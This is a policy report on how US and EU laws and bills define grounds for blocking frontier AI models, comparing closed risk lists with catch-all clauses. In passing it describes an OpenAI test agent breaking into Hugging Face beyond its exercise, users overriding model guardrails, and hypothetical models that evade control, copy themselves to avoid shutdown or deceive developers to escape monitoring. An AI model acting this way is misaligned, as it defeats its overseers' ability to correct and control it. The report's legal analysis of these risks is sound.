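# Grounds for blocking an AI model: listed catastrophic risks or a catch-all clause

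## What a ground for disapproval is, and who can block a model today

A ground for disapproval is a reason that a law accepts for keeping an AI model from release, restricting its use, or withdrawing it from people who already use it. A law that gives officials this power has to state its grounds, and drafters have used either a closed list or a catch-all clause. A closed list names every accepted risk, usually help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Officials cannot block a model over a risk that is not on the list, however serious it looks. A catch-all clause uses general words, such as "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act or "national security" in many older statutes, and leaves an official to judge what they cover. Most recent US proposals use closed lists.

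Suppose a developer gives a new model to government testers. The model is no useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen and is mediocre at breaking into computers, so it passes both tests. But the testers also find that it can do AI research by itself, well enough to build a stronger successor with nobody checking the work, and the law they work under does not list AI research. If that list is closed, the government may not stop the release unless someone can show how the ability would lead to a harm on the list. With a catch-all clause, the government probably could stop it, provided the official can defend the decision in court. As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States creates a dedicated power to block a model for catastrophic risk on any ground.

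### The parts of a blocking power

People who disagree about whether an AI bill is strict or lenient are often looking at different parts of it. A blocking power has at least five:

- the ground, meaning the reason that justifies intervention;
- the models covered, which a law can define by computing power, training cost, revenue or type of customer;
- the evidence, meaning what an official must show, and how firmly, before acting;
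- the decision-maker, who may be a cabinet secretary, an agency, a court or a private auditor with a government licence;
- the remedy, meaning what the decision-maker can then do.

Remedies vary. Refusal before release keeps a model from customers until someone approves it, while suspension halts it temporarily. Withdrawal comes after release and works badly if people have already downloaded the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it run). Limits on internal use restrict the developer's own staff. These limits might matter most for the model in the example, since a system that does AI research can do that work inside the company before any customer has access to the system.

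The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, puts a narrow ground beside a strong remedy. Its emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Few situations would qualify. Once one does, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model's development as well as its deployment, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out, so an order could reach training and in-house research along with sales. A company that ignored the order would face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

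Federal law already has a very broad ground for action that could cover the release of an AI model, but it gives no power to block the model. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, discuss a provision of the Homeland Security Act that lets the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency act when a "significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. The term covers demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, and also to "public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. The provision only gives the director the use of a fund that pays for help such as vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection.

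A power to block a model can fail because it covers too little, even if its ground and remedy both look adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Lieu and Moran filed the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken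 into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was part of an internal OpenAI test and ran on an unreleased model. On a plain reading, the bill might therefore not have covered the breach that prompted it, although a lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agent entered another company's systems.

### Models, tests and safeguards

Bills of this kind apply to frontier models, general-purpose systems near the limit of what current AI can do. That limit moves, so drafters usually define these models by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER text that Obernolte filed in the U.S. House of Representatives sets the threshold above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer can calculate that number in advance, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous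 a model is. Under the July text, officials may raise the threshold but not lower it. A smaller model with an alarming ability would therefore stay outside the law, whatever grounds for disapproval the law contained.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In the best-known example from 2026, which Ball and Frazier recount, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. Such an evaluation doesn't measure how likely an attack is once the developer has added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or restricting who may use it. Anthropic later released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use, and within days there were reports that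 users could override the guardrails. An official who relies on the capability evaluation alone may block a model that is safe enough in practice, but to rely on the safeguards, the official has to know how well they hold against people who try to get around them.

Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of doing harm, compared with the other tools that person has. A model that only repeats what is in any university textbook on a dangerous subject has knowledge of that subject but gives little uplift. The FRONTIER Act has a legal version of this idea. It counts help with a weapon only where that help "is not publicly available".

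Loss of control, meaning that a model acts outside its developer's or user's control, needs a different kind of evidence, because there may be no malicious user whose chances of success a tester could compare with and without the model. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's evaluation prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, and the attack then reached a company that was not part of the exercise. A tester looking for loss of control has to examine what the model does when instructions, incentives and barriers conflict, and testing its chemistry knowledge will not help much with that.

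### How the question became practical in 2026

As late as March 2026, the White House was telling Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* contrasts this with the policy of three months later. In April, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected companies and the government. Some people dismissed this as publicity, but the British test results made that view harder to defend, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

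The Trump administration then began to consider a review system for new models. In May, Ball and Frazier looked for a law that could make such a review compulsory and found no good candidate. They thought courts would probably reject the readings of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act that a mandate would need. The Defense Production Act of 1950 looked more promising, since President Biden had used it in 2023 to require testing, in an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. But its main titles concern priority contracts for national defence and incentives to produce critical materials, and its power to gather information exists mostly to check the country's industrial readiness. Compelling a company to hand over a model fits none of these neatly. They recommended a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks at the Center for AI Standards and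 Innovation (CAISI). This Commerce Department office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and already tested models by agreement with the leading laboratories.

The administration took roughly that course on 2 June, when the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to HSF Kramer's summary, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can examine its cyber abilities and other national-security concerns. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement. It also provides for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", though by late June the government had published no definitions, standards or procedures. Officials may therefore examine a fairly open-ended range of concerns, but the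 order gives them no power to refuse release.

In Congress, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed, and LawAI reports that she named Mythos's cyber abilities as her reason. They released a nearly 300-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. The Kill Switch bill was introduced the same day, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

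### Who can block a model in December 2026

Today, it is mostly the developer who can block a model. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos, and a company that dislikes its test results can still release the model. The executive order gives the government early access to a model if the developer agrees. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models from 12 to 30 June, but those controls cover foreign access, and Congress did not write them as a safety test for AI. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can find a problem, but hiring one does not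 give the government the power to keep the model off the market.

State law adds duties of a different kind. Tam's *United States* describes a California act, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut requires only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The federal bills are still proposals.

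Three of those bills would change who can block a model. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though she says they are still talking. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rewrite was to leave stricter state laws in force and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before any release, which they regard as a formal version of what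 the administration already does in practice. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use, whereas the other two rely on independent verification organisations.

The SAFE draft would let CAISI require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft's emergency ground also sounds broader than FRONTIER's. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of stopping models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" and mentions no list of ways the danger must arise. But a press release is weak evidence of what a statute will contain, and a definitions section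 could narrow that phrase a great deal.

Other proposals go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters would require prior government approval for high-risk systems and oblige companies to prevent "systemic risks and public harm", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence on the ground of its capability alone, with no finding needed about weapons or cyberattacks. Some of the industry now accepts a blocking power in principle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

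It is doubtful that any of this will become law soon. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the same weeks. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from early December, found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill and noted that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a blocking power will need either Trump's signature or a fair number of Republican votes. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce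 Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months later, in mid-2028 if the new Congress passed the bill in its first weeks.

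## How a closed list of catastrophic risks is written

The FRONTIER Act, now numbered H.R. 9925, shows how much drafting goes into a closed list. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives it three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and has it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The list sits inside the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk". In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a risk meets that definition only if all of the following are true:

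- the risk is foreseeable and material;
- a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would materially contribute to the harm;
- the harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property;
- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident the model does something the bill names, such as helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control;
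- none of three exclusions applies.

The drafters took most of this wording from California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act incorporates many safety provisions from state laws. But SB 53 is a disclosure law and doesn't give anyone the power to block a model.

Lawyers will fight over the word "material" in a blocking law, because it helps determine whether the government can stop a product that cost billions of dollars to develop. In a disclosure law, the definition determines what a company has to write about, and a company that is unsure whether a risk is "material" can easily add a paragraph on it.

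### How likely the harm must be, and how large

The bill does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it. This standard limits what developers have to plan for, but it does less to restrain an official who wants to issue an order. The official has already anticipated the harm and only has to show that the fear is reasonable.

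"Material" must exclude trivial risks, but the bill sets no probability threshold. A one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster might count, and a one-in-a-billion chance presumably would not. Officials and courts would have to decide where to draw the line. The severity floor is exact, but combining it with a vague probability gives some odd results.

The floor can exclude a risk even when its expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is higher than that of a risk that qualifies. Suppose testers conclude that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an autonomous cyberattack that destroys $200 billion of property. That loss is far above the floor, so the risk qualifies if 1% is material, which seems likely for a loss of that size. If another model is almost certain to carry out an attack that destroys $900 million of property, the risk does not qualify, because a loss that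 size is below the floor at any probability. This result is defensible, since the expected loss is $2 billion for the first model and about $900 million for the second. But a 1% chance of a $1.1 billion attack could also qualify, even though its expected loss is only $11 million.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together toward the threshold of more than 50, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $800 million of property would meet neither threshold. Many people would think that attack worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody, which would meet the property threshold. The definition does not require the victims to live in the United States.

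Another part of the bill does weigh a risk's probability against its size. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion loss could pass if its benefits were plausibly worth more than $2 billion. It would still pose a catastrophic risk, because the bill's definition of that term doesn't include benefits. So if the risk was also imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could have grounds for an emergency order against a model even though an auditor had approved the developer's mitigation. Where the danger is to life, the auditor would have to compare deaths with economic benefits, and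 the bill gives no formula for doing so.

The developer's conduct has to contribute materially to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. The ground can therefore cover a model that supplies one difficult step in a plot where people do everything else. The term "storage" covers a company whose poor security lets a thief copy the weights. The terms "development" and "use" cover what happens inside the company before any customer has the model.

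### What counts as damage, and as one incident

Property in the bill can be tangible or intangible, but excludes the lost value of equity. This exclusion makes sense because an embarrassing failure at a large listed company could otherwise pass the $1 billion floor many times over without damaging anything else. Lau and colleagues report, for example, that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November over a personal scandal.

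Stolen money would count as lost property, and a stolen trade secret probably would too. Lost income is harder to classify. If a model disabled a payment network for a week and shops missed $3 billion in sales, the developer could argue that the shops had lost no property and that only the cost of repairing the network counted. The government would answer that intangible property includes a business's right to use the network. A definition of damage that mentioned economic loss would have avoided this dispute, but it would also have made the damage threshold much easier to reach.

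The single-incident test may exclude more than the dollar figure does. Suppose a model attacks three banks in three different months and causes $400 million in damage each time. The total is $1.2 billion, but if these are three incidents, none reaches the floor. The government might reply that the model used the same software flaw each time, or followed one plan, so the three attacks were one incident. The bill does not define "incident", so either side could win.

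Harm spread over many victims raises the same problem on a larger scale. A self-copying program that infects 10,000 companies and costs each $150,000 does $1.5 billion in damage, and most people would call its release a single incident. A model that tricks 100,000 people into sending it $15,000 each also takes $1.5 billion, but each fraud has its own victim and conversation. The bill lists theft by false pretence among the things a model might do, so its drafters evidently meant to cover fraud. But fraud usually consists of many small thefts, and the single-incident test could exclude most of it.

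To block a model before release, an official would have to predict the size of the harm and whether it would come all at once, and a test result is an odd basis for those predictions.

### The named pathways

Even an enormous harm counts only if the model does something on the list. One item on the federal list is providing assistance that "is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. California's version covers "expert-level assistance" and omits cyber weapons. The federal wording could therefore cover help below expert level, as long as that help is not publicly available.

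Another pathway is conduct by the model itself, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The conduct can be a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual did it. The drafters used this comparison with a human offender because no court can convict a model of murder. The comparison works well enough if a model empties bank accounts, but it works badly for crimes that depend on a state of mind, such as murder, because the bill has no rule for deciding what a model intended.

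If a hospital group let a model set drug doses without supervision, one faulty update could lead to overdoses that kill 60 patients. A doctor who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter or only liable for negligence, and the bill lists neither. The deaths would exceed the bill's minimum harm, arguably come from a single incident, and involve no human oversight, but the bill would still not cover them unless a court accepted that the model had evaded somebody's control. The list also omits arson and sabotage. If a model with authorised access to a factory wrecked $2 billion of machinery by running it too fast, that would not be theft, and it would be hard to call it a cyberattack.

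How the bill treats a cyberattack also depends on human supervision. The pathway for autonomous conduct covers a model that breaks into a power grid on its own, but not one that a criminal directs closely, because that direction is meaningful human oversight. In the second case, the government would have to show that the model helped develop or release a "cyber weapon", another term the bill does not define, in a way that was not otherwise available. It seems sensible that the federal drafters added cyber weapons to California's list, since otherwise a supervised attack could cause any amount of damage and not count.

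The remaining pathway is evading the control of the developer or a user. It is probably the widest item on the list because it involves no weapon or comparison with a crime, but its exact scope depends on the meaning of "evading". A model that copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down has evaded control on any reading, while one that misunderstands an instruction has not, at least in ordinary English. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are closer to the first case, although OpenAI had prompted them to attempt hacking. To justify an order based on that breach, an official would still have to show that a similar escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

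The bill's test for reporting is much wider. A "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum level of harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So officials could receive a report of a serious loss of control and have no ground for acting on it.

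### The exclusions

One of the definition's three exclusions fits poorly with the weapons pathway. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broad, general-purpose AI model). Without the quoted condition, the release of one model that provides dangerous information would exempt later models that provide the same information. Suppose Company A releases a model that explains a dangerous laboratory technique that no book or website describes, and Company B then prepares to release a model that explains it equally well. Company B cannot use the exclusion, because the only public source is another AI model.

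The weapons pathway has no such condition. It applies only to assistance that is not publicly available, and B's lawyers would say that A's model has already made the assistance available to everyone. On that argument, B's model falls outside the pathway even though the exclusion doesn't cover it. A court might well read the two provisions together and reject the argument, since otherwise the condition in the exclusion would achieve little. But it would be safer to repeat the condition in the pathway. California's phrase "expert-level assistance" doesn't create this problem.

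The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the military used a model in a lawful strike that killed 60 people, this would not be a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

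### Does the risk have to be near, or the harm?

The emergency power requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can exist long before the harm it leads to, so the definition leaves unclear whether the harm must also be near.

Suppose testers find in March that a model gives substantial help in making a pathogen, and that a person who began work immediately would need nine months. The risk exists in March, but nobody can be hurt before December. If a present risk is enough, the Secretary can act at once, but if the harm must be near, the Secretary has to wait until late in the year or until there is evidence of an actual plot. By then the model may have been public for months, and if the developer released the weights, an order would come too late. This distinction matters less for cyberattacks, which could follow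 a release within hours.

The wider reading fits the text better. "Present or impending" describes the catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of harm, not the harm itself. A developer would reply that almost every material risk from an existing model is present in this sense, so "imminent" would add almost nothing, and courts dislike readings that leave a word with no purpose. The developer could also argue that "imminent" normally means about to happen, and that Congress would not have used the word if it wanted the power to apply in ordinary times.

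The government can answer that "imminent" is not a wasted word even on the wider reading. It would still exclude risks from models that a company only plans to build, while "impending" would cover a model due to finish training next month. Because the word keeps a purpose, though a small one, the wider reading looks stronger, but it makes the emergency power much less exceptional than its name suggests. Congress could settle the matter by referring to any model that exists or is in training, or by requiring that the harm be likely within a fixed number of days.

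### Anthropic's two versions

Other lists use much of the same language and differ mainly in their pathways. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The company chose these because it thinks the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It expects that the set may need to change. It recommends wording the definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

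In October Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. What the public knows of its terms comes from a Politico report, which Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* both relay. This table's entries for the draft are therefore less certain than the others.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026, as Reuters relays it |
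|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity floor | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | "Significant death, injury, or damage", in line with SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Only by reference to SB 53 | Unknown |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological | Biological |
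| Cyberattacks by the model | Without meaningful human oversight | Same | Offensive cyber operations generally | Cyberattacks |
| Conduct comparable to a crime | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same | Not a category | Not among the reported pathways |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or a user | Same | Included | Evading the developer's controls |
| Automated R&D | Not a pathway | Not a pathway | Included if it could worsen the other three risks | Not among the reported pathways |
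| Imminence | For emergency orders | No such test | Only for provisional remedies | Required for any block |
| Power to block | Yes | No | Several options | Yes, through a federal judge |

The June framework covers automated research and development only in "key domains" where it could accelerate or amplify the biological, cyber and control risks. The category would include a model that automates the search for software flaws, but presumably not one that automates research into better batteries. Even with this limit, the framework's list is wider than the FRONTIER Act's. Under the framework, developers would have to test for the ability and publish the results, and an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk in that category could support a block.

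The October draft, as reported, allows a block only where the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told both news agencies that the bill represents the proposals in the framework. This could be true of the bill as a whole if companies must still test for automated R&D, but the draft seems to have dropped that category as a ground for blocking. The government could then block the AI-research model from the opening example only if it could connect the model to one of the three listed dangers.

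The framework also offers, as one option for a blocking power, a list of four violations. One is a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The other three are procedural and cover cases where the developer has not completed and published the required reports, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, or the evaluator had too little time or access. An agency could respond to a violation by barring the company from deploying further models until it corrected the problem, and for the procedural violations it would not have to prove that any model was dangerous. Anthropic pairs this with an optional limit that would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Under that limit, an official who disagreed with an evaluation that found no significant catastrophic risk could not block the model, even over a listed catastrophic risk.

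According to Reuters, the October draft would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they find an "imminent enumerated risk". The word "imminent" is ambiguous in the same way as in the FRONTIER Act, but the reporting duty is a small clue to its meaning. Evaluators examine a model at intervals and seldom see an attack being planned, so the duty makes more sense if a risk can be imminent because of what the model can do. The full text may contain a definition that contradicts this reading.

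The draft would also prohibit every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This may matter as much as the choice of pathways, because a list in one statute does not by itself stop officials from using another, as happened in June with the export controls on Anthropic's models. Under the draft, no federal official could suspend a model over a risk that was not on the list. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

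### The Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They were close to a proposal, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl. Disagreements with Anthropic held it up. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

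Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a draft was circulating among AI companies and advocacy groups in early September, but the senators had not released it. Their public descriptions leave the ground for blocking a model unclear. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Taken literally, that is narrower than any list in the table, since it omits cyberattacks and loss of control, the two dangers that had done most to bring the subject before Congress. Klobuchar spoke more generally of the "greatest risks posed by AI models". Neither senator was drafting statutory language, so the wording of a post or press statement is limited evidence of what the bill would cover.

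Reuters reported on 11 September that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They also wanted to let the government block models it deemed unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

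A bill of this kind could have a closed list of harms and still leave officials a lot of discretion. Suppose the only listed harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, and a company screens users' questions but does not check who the users are. Officials could disagree about whether that is reasonable, which depends on what such checks cost, how well they work and what other companies do. Their discretion would also depend on how the senators linked the blocking power to the duty to take reasonable steps. If a model is "unsafe" whenever its developer has failed in that duty, the government could block it for poor precautions alone. If the government must separately show a catastrophic risk, poor precautions would only be part of the evidence.

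The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November, with Republicans about to lose the Senate, he said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). By then John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, was proposing a new select committee on AI, and Cruz objected that taking the subject away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

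## The kinds of catch-all clause

A catch-all clause avoids disputes about whether a danger fits a named pathway, but officials and courts then have to decide what its general words cover. A few words at the end of a list may give them very little discretion beyond the listed risks, while a phrase such as "social stability" can cover almost anything.

### A residual clause at the end of a list

The best-known residual clause in an AI bill is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill was built around "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

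- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
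- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

The last item is the residual clause. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to design and steer a swarm of small drones carrying ordinary explosives, and kills several hundred people in a stadium. The explosives are not one of the listed weapons, the attack is not a cyberattack, and the item on limited oversight probably doesn't apply because the group directs the model closely. The residual clause would almost certainly cover the attack. The same attack would be hard to fit into any pathway in the FRONTIER Act, which has no residual clause.

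Courts usually read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list narrowly. Under the rule of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", a court presumes that general words following specific ones cover only similar things, since otherwise the legislature would have had no reason to list the specific ones. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. Read alone, those words could cover most of the American workforce, but the Court limited them to transportation workers.

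Courts do not always apply the presumption. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Court held that "any other law enforcement officer" included prison guards, even though the preceding words referred to customs and excise officers. The majority thought the general phrase was clear and saw no obvious feature shared by the preceding items that should limit it.

A court might have ruled either way on whether SB 1047 covered a model that deceives millions of voters. The developer would argue that every listed harm involves death, injury or the loss of property, and that a stolen election involves none of these. The state would answer that the legislature chose severity as the feature to compare, so a court should not also require a similar kind of harm. The developer's argument looks better, because "public safety and security" is an odd way to describe an election, and it is hard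 to say whether a corrupted vote is as severe as $500 million of damage. The state would have an easier case against a model that brought down a payment system, since the losses would at least be in dollars.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised an earlier draft as covering "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", whereas the final bill referred to harms. The change made less difference than the wording suggests. Although a threat can exist before anyone is hurt, the final bill prohibited release whenever there was an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, so the state would not have had to wait for the harm itself.

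SB 1047 did not require any official to approve a model. The developer had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state Attorney General could sue for an injunction if the developer got it wrong. A judge would therefore have made the final decision on what "comparable severity" meant. This limits official discretion, but the developer has to guess the meaning before release. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later ones.

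The clause would have added less for the model in the opening example, which can do AI research unaided. SB 1047 would already have required a developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that a model could help create another model in a way that might cause a critical harm. To stop the release, though, the state would still have needed a believable route from the research ability to a grave harm. A residual clause lets officials act on pathways that aren't listed, but they must still identify a harm.

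No court ever interpreted the clause. When California legislated again in 2025, its list in SB 53 had no residual clause.

### A general standard: the EU's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act applies one general standard, "systemic risk", to the most capable models. Two online copies of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* and Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, reproduce the definition beside the article that uses it. A systemic risk must:

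- be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means roughly the capabilities of the most advanced ones;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are so widely used or because they damage, or could foreseeably damage, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole";
- be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model.

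The AI Act's definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, or specify how the harm must come about. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it can cover harm that builds up slowly. Suppose 50 million Europeans use companion chatbots built on one model, and researchers find that the model makes a small share of teenage users much more likely to harm themselves. The FRONTIER Act would not apply, because no single incident kills 50 people, but the effect on public health could meet the AI Act's definition.

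The developer could still reasonably argue that much weaker models have the same effect on teenagers, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. This requirement of specificity is the main limit in the definition, and it excludes much of the ordinary harm from chatbots. Whether it excludes this example depends on whether the model is harmful because it is unusually persuasive or because it is always available.

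#### What the Commission can do about it

The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require changes under Article 93.

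According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- mitigation, where an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
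- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine. Christoph gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

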